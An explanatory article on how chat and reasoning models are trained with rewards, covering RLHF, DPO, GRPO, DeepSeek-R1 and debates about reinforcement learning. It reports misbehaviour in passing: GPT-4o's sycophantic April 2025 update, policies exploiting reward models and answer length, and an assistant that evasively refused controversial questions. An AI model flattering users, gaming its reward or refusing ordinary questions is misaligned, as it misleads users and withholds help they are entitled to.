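# Reward design for training AI agents, from chat assistants to agent swarms

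## How chat assistants were trained on human preferences, 2017–2025

Reward design means choosing the scores that guide an AI system's training. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, are trained in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Post-training, which covers all later training, turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes code or carries out tasks on a computer. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a procedure scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For chat assistants, the scores came mostly from people who compared answers, or from a model that imitated their judgments.

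A model trained only to predict text may continue an instruction instead of following it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French. That is a plausible continuation of a web page of writing assignments, but it is no use to the person who asked. After post-training, the same model wrote the story.

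### The parts of a training run

The *policy* is the model seen as a rule: for any text so far, it gives every possible next token a probability, and so it gives every possible answer a probability too. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, with everything the model wrote and every tool result it received. The *reward* is the number that the attempt earns. Training algorithms usually subtract a baseline from it, an estimate of what the policy would have earned on that task anyway, and the difference is the *advantage*. Suppose the policy typically earns 0.5 on some prompt. An answer that earns 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3, and training raises its probability. An answer that earns 0.4 has an advantage of −0.1, and training lowers its probability a little. In the simplest algorithms the change to the model's parameters is proportional to

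$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and $A$ the advantage.

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and reading their results. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs the tools, delivers messages and manages how much of the history the model receives. Reinforcement learning changes the model but not the harness. An NVIDIA developer guide recommends it when an agent keeps making the same tool-call mistakes, since a better harness does not always fix them. The simplest case is a chat answer, where the model uses no tools and receives one reward for one answer.

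According to Ouyang and colleagues, Paul Christiano and others developed learning from human preferences in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and from 2019 several teams applied it to summarising text. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT models extended it to nearly anything a customer might type, and their training method became the standard description of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

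### Demonstrations and comparisons

The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is training by imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them write the answers they would want to see. It then trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. As in pretraining, this training raised the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but the text now consisted of requests and good replies.

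Imitation requires people to write good answers. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, so in the next step contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. These comparisons are used to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters.

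What connects a number to a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the formula sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Take two answers with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$, so the reward model predicts that a rater would pick the first answer 73% of the time. A difference of 3.0 would mean about 95%. Training chooses the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, by minimising

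$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the answer that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater did pick the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The larger loss pushes the two scores together harder than the smaller one pushes them apart.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same 73%. A pair of bad answers also produces the same kind of data as a pair of good ones. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and OpenAI shifted it so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of 0.

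Two contractors from the training group made the same choice in only about 73% of cases, and to limit costs, OpenAI had just one rater judge most comparisons. OpenAI also split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. What the models learned therefore carried over to other people from the same pool with a small loss, and their accuracy was close to the rate at which those people agreed with one another.

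### Optimising against the reward model

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. It used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. For each prompt the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which holds back how far any single update can move the policy, turns the score into a change of the model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, is

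$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy after supervised fine-tuning, frozen as a reference. The second term is a charge for drift. If the policy now gives an answer ten times the probability that the reference gave it, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the charge is $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$, and an answer with a score of 2.0 counts for 1.77. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the reference policy's, and its scores become guesswork on answers that look very different.

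Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the model worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss they called an alignment tax. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss, but increasing the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ did not.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when each request to GPT-3 began with a helpful prompt. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required answers to use only a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's. Reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3, which largely explains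 why other developers adopted the method.

The main measure of success, though, was the preference of raters from the same vendors, who followed OpenAI's instructions. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The model learned to do what these raters rewarded, sometimes to excess. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their own instructions, which had told raters to reward modesty about what one knows.

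### Fewer moving parts and fewer raters

RLHF needs a reward model, a policy, a frozen reference and, with PPO, a fourth network that estimates the baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the comparisons can train the policy directly. Their argument starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus the drift penalty is

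$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little use as it stands. But it also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

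The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other at each training step, with a larger step when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model and no new answers generated during training. The reward is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the new and old policies give an answer. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as good at summarization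 and single-turn dialogue.

Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements under about ten written principles, a method described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Its contractors had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. In the new method, a model that RLHF has already made helpful answers a provocative request, criticises its answer in light of one principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this for several rounds, each with a randomly drawn principle, and the final rewrites serve as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train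 the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model), which is then used for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. Some of this gain must come from a change of instructions, because these workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the human labels behind the older assistant had favoured evasion. The gain in legibility is clearer, because the method replaces tens of thousands of comparisons, which nobody could read and make sense of as a whole, with ten principles that anyone can read. The method still relies on human judgement for the principles and for every helpfulness label.

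### Over-optimisation

A reward model stands in for human raters, and training against it favours answers that it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels for clean curves would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how both the proxy and the gold model scored its answers.

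The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. Gao and colleagues wrote the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the drift from the starting policy, with zero as the starting policy's average. They tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning. The other was reranking, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The curves were

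$$R_{\text{rerank}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. The reranking curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero, no better than the untrained policy, at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the parabolic form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

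Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better among the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers even when the extra length no longer helps. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model learned almost nothing. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. In their runs, the drift penalty did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift and had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

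DPO has the same problem, even though it drops the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. The logarithmic curve fitted these results well, but a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

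How far a policy may safely drift ought to depend on how much its designers know about people's preferences, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a figure on this. In a simplified mathematical model they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted drift. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, further drift brings nothing and risks a decline. The logarithm is unforgiving: taken at face value, doubling the largest achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. The upper limit holds however one uses the comparisons, so no cleverer way of fitting a reward model gets around it. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons the law accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. These labels, too, came from a reward model,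 this time with 70 billion parameters.

All of these experiments treat the gold score as right by definition, a limitation that Gao and colleagues point out in their own. Real raters introduce a further error, because what a rater prefers can differ from what the designers, or the rater on reflection, would want. Collecting more comparisons cannot remove that error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

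That second kind of error describes what happened to ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. OpenAI rolled out an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

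By then OpenAI was training its models on many reward signals at once, which measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI was also improving, sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

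Combining reward signals can favor flattery even when no single signal is absurd. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With the thumbs signal weighted at 0.5, the frank answer scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.23 to 1.14, so training reinforces flattery.

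OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured users' immediate approval, which was much the same thing the new reward had trained the model to produce.

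The causal explanation comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote that the changes "may have played a part" but published no experiment that removed one signal at a time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project and had since left OpenAI. He called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

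### Preference training in 2026

Preference training has since become one part of a larger process, in which much of the reward comes from verifiers, programs that score an attempt automatically. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model whose primary stage of reinforcement learning used verifiers. A second stage trained software engineering, and RLHF followed to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of the interaction. For the model's successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), NVIDIA used both kinds of reward together, sending each sample to a verifier or a reward model depending on its task.

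People are now even less directly involved, but they still play a part. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from September, includes an RLHF stage with no new human labels. It takes its prompts from a public set of human comparisons, but it ignores the human choices when training the policy and uses a publicly available reward model to score every answer. It also penalizes length as a precaution against the problem that Gao and colleagues described four years earlier. Among commercial developers, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" as one of its crowd workers' jobs in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

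### What the score covers

All these methods base the reward on the text of an answer alone, regardless of who or what rates it. In InstructGPT's training, the policy received a prompt, wrote one reply and received a score, and then the episode ended. The score could not depend on whether the user followed the advice, whether it turned out well, or whether it harmed someone outside the conversation.

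The raters did not see where an answer would appear or what a customer would do with it, and they could not fill in these details by guessing. Early in the project, OpenAI asked them to mark whether answers were "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it required too much speculation about later use. Instead, it had them mark things visible in the text, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

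ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users, who know their own situation, but these ratings, too, recorded reactions soon after reading a reply. In its first statement on the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

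## Rewards from automatic checks, 2024–2025

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, the verifier can be a short program that compares the model's answer with it, so there is no need to predict what a human rater would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from a verifier, usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

Answer checkers are attractive mainly because, unlike reward models, they do not become less reliable as the policy changes. They apply the same comparison to every attempt. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it kept reward models out of its training on reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in large training runs, and because retraining them to keep up would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. Verifiers also have faults, and incomplete tests in particular leave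 room for reward hacking.

### What a program can check

Exact answers are the simplest to check. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, so that the verifier can find it and test whether it is equivalent to the stored answer. For programming problems, the verifier compiles the model's code and runs it against a set of test cases. Formal proofs allow a stricter check, because a proof assistant such as Isabelle accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Format checks can apply to almost any text but test much less, such as whether an answer stays under a word limit or keeps the reasoning separate from the final answer.

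An answer checker checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation. A proof assistant also checks the reasoning, but someone first has to state the problem in its formal language.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Tülu 3 is a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. RLVR was the last stage of post-training, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and used school word problems (GSM8K), competition math problems (MATH) and instructions with checkable constraints. In the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, then rose to 67.3 with RLVR. Other scores changed less, with GSM8K rising from 94.2 to 95.5, instruction following rising from 85.0 to 86.0, and one coding test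 falling from 97.2 to 95.9.

OpenAI had by then previewed o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, name large-scale RLVR as the key driver behind o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5. These models also use far more computation per question. According to lecture slides by OpenAI's Noam Brown (Brown, in *RL for LLMs*), o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. DeepSeek published much more than OpenAI about how it trained its model, so R1 is the one outsiders can examine.

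### GRPO

DeepSeek already had an algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* as a version of PPO that needs less memory and compute. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a network typically about as large as the policy, which has to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. That is hard to learn when the only reward arrives after the last token. GRPO drops the value model and has the policy attempt the same question several times, using the average reward of those attempts as the baseline. The "group" is the set of attempts at one question, although researchers later adapted the method to teams of agents.

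For $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is $2/8 = 0.25$. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The advantages of the two correct attempts add up to the same size as those of the six wrong ones. This calculation divides by the number of attempts, $G$, inside the standard deviation, as does *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Software that divides by $G-1$ would give +1.62 and −0.54.

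More generally, if a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Training therefore reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, that success has an advantage of +2.65, but if seven succeed, each has an advantage of only +0.38.

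If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of each advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards provide no signal for updating the policy. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, requires each group to have at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

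This means a model needs many attempts at a very hard problem to learn from it. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of containing a success. With 64 attempts, the number that Shao, Wang and colleagues used, the chance rises to 47%, though a larger group doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

The advantages enter an objective that the training algorithm maximises, averaged over questions and groups:

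$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$ of that attempt, divided by the token's probability when the attempt was generated. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.

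Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token from a correct attempt has advantage +1.73. If the token's probability has risen to 1.5 times its old value, the unclipped product is 2.60 and the clipped one is 2.08. The minimum is 2.08, which no longer grows with the probability, so training stops pushing the probability up once the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.2. For a token from a wrong attempt, training stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls to 0.8. But if that token's probability has risen to 1.5 times its old value, the minimum is the unclipped −0.87, and training still pushes the probability back down. DeepSeek chose a very loose $\varepsilon$ of 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because tight limits cut off learning from many tokens.

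The last term is the drift penalty familiar from RLHF, estimated one token at a time:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1,$$

with both probabilities taken at the same token. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled since the reference adds 0.19. Both *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* leave the penalty out to encourage exploration. That is easier to justify with a verifier than with a reward model.

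Critics have objected to two features of the formula. The first is dividing by $|y_i|$, which gives each token of a 1,000-token failure a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token failure and so penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. The second is giving every token of an attempt the same $A_i$, whether it is the decisive step or a comma. Li and colleagues masked tokens one at a time, measured how much the model's distribution over final answers shifted, and gave the influential tokens more of the credit. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, this raised the average benchmark score from 51.3 with GRPO to 53.7, while random weights gave 51.1. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes another method of this kind, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score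 on a competition test from 50% to 56% and more than doubled the length of its reasoning. Both projects tested their methods only on mathematics.

GRPO's first training run used a learned reward model, though that model's training labels came from checking answers. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. Its score on a Chinese benchmark rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, even though the training questions were all in English.

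### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported post-training a model almost entirely with rewards from a verifier. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model explored. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for a correct result and one for following that format, and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

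Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks the accuracy of the model, R1-Zero, over the run on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer of several attempts gave 86.7%. Both scores are above the human participants' average. The first version of the paper gave the single-attempt score as 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) and other early accounts repeat.

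The model's answers also grew longer throughout training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks of earlier steps and changes of approach. In one example, an intermediate version stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. The word "wait" suddenly became more frequent at about that stage of training. DeepSeek interpreted this as a reasoning strategy that nobody had taught the model. The result changed minds because the method was so simple. Training a strong base model on questions with known answers, using a rule to check its responses, had produced a gain of 62 points without any demonstrations of how to reason.

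R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This extra reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then did another round of supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning, which used verifiers for reasoning tasks and reward models for general requests. Only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps used preference rewards, because DeepSeek found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

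### One attempt against many

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large $k$ approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

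In earlier work at DeepSeek, Shao, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer among several attempts but not pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They concluded that it seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce.

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with the models they were trained from, including Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. They used six mathematics benchmarks, along with tests on code and on problems with images. The RLVR models scored higher at $k=1$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

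A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its pass@1 across the two problems is 6%, and with 256 attempts at each it almost certainly solves both. Training then raises A's success rate to 90% and lowers B's to 0%. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50%.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer. To test for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could still solve. The base model had produced at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. The coding results followed the same pattern, and guessing rarely produces a program that passes a full set of tests. The evidence is weaker for their claim that the base model already contains the RLVR model's ways of reasoning. That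 claim rests partly on a comparison of probabilities for only two competition problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

They also tried distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated R1 stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Imitation can bring in solutions that the small model would never have written, whereas RLVR reinforces only what the model itself has produced. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved, argues on theoretical grounds that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. This is the zero-advantage case again. The argument holds for one problem considered alone, but training on problems that the model can solve also changes how it answers the ones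 it cannot.

### Random rewards

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities the model already has, the reward may not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a team unconnected with DeepSeekMath, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with progressively worse rewards. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

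| Reward | Attempts that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Those that match the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Those that match a plausible but incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | About half of all attempts, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with anything inside an answer box | 13.8 |

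The effect depended heavily on the model. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute, improved clearly only with rewards based on true answers, and most Llama and OLMo models did not improve or got worse with random rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, true answers clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

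The team noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, but this explains only part of the 21-point gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, moving from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. Answers of one or both kinds must therefore also have become more accurate.

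Rewards set by coin toss contain no information about which habits to strengthen, so something else must favour the common ones. In a revised version of the paper, Shao, Li and colleagues traced this to the clip in GRPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches its upper limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 would reach its limit at 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so the clip never cuts off an upward push on it. Downward pushes on it still stop at 0.72, so common tokens gain when averaged over many random rewards.

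Others attribute the gains from spurious rewards to leaked test questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, cites an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1-8B for only 3.8%. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. As evidence against the clipping explanation, the review cites work that found the bias from clipping too small to provide a learning signal and reported gains on models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

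An experiment from October 2026 provides evidence that the effect is not specific to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens in place of questions, again with random rewards. When each string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were very different. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the training prompts contained no maths problems, the models cannot have improved by recalling answers to them. More likely, the instruction triggered a way of answering that the model already had, and the updates made the model use it more often.

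Rewarding correct answers still worked best on fresh questions. But a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a new reward works unless a random reward does clearly worse on the same model.

### New evidence in 2026

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides of the ability dispute could be partly right. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success shrinks exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 100-step problem about twice in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance becomes 0.6%, and at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 78% of the time. The model can then solve problems that it would never have solved in practice before, without having learned any new kind of step.

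*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) challenges Yue and colleagues most directly. As RLVR proceeded, the researchers retested problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and a noticeable fraction became solvable. Chance may explain some of these, because a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 of them 60% of the time, so even the unchanged model would solve a few on a second run. Another experiment avoids this uncertainty. Training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 over the whole benchmark above the base model's. Training on easier problems could lower it, and the drop was larger the easier they were. On this account, the decline that Yue and colleagues measured comes largely from continuing to train on problems the model already solves, and it can hide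 real gains on other problems.

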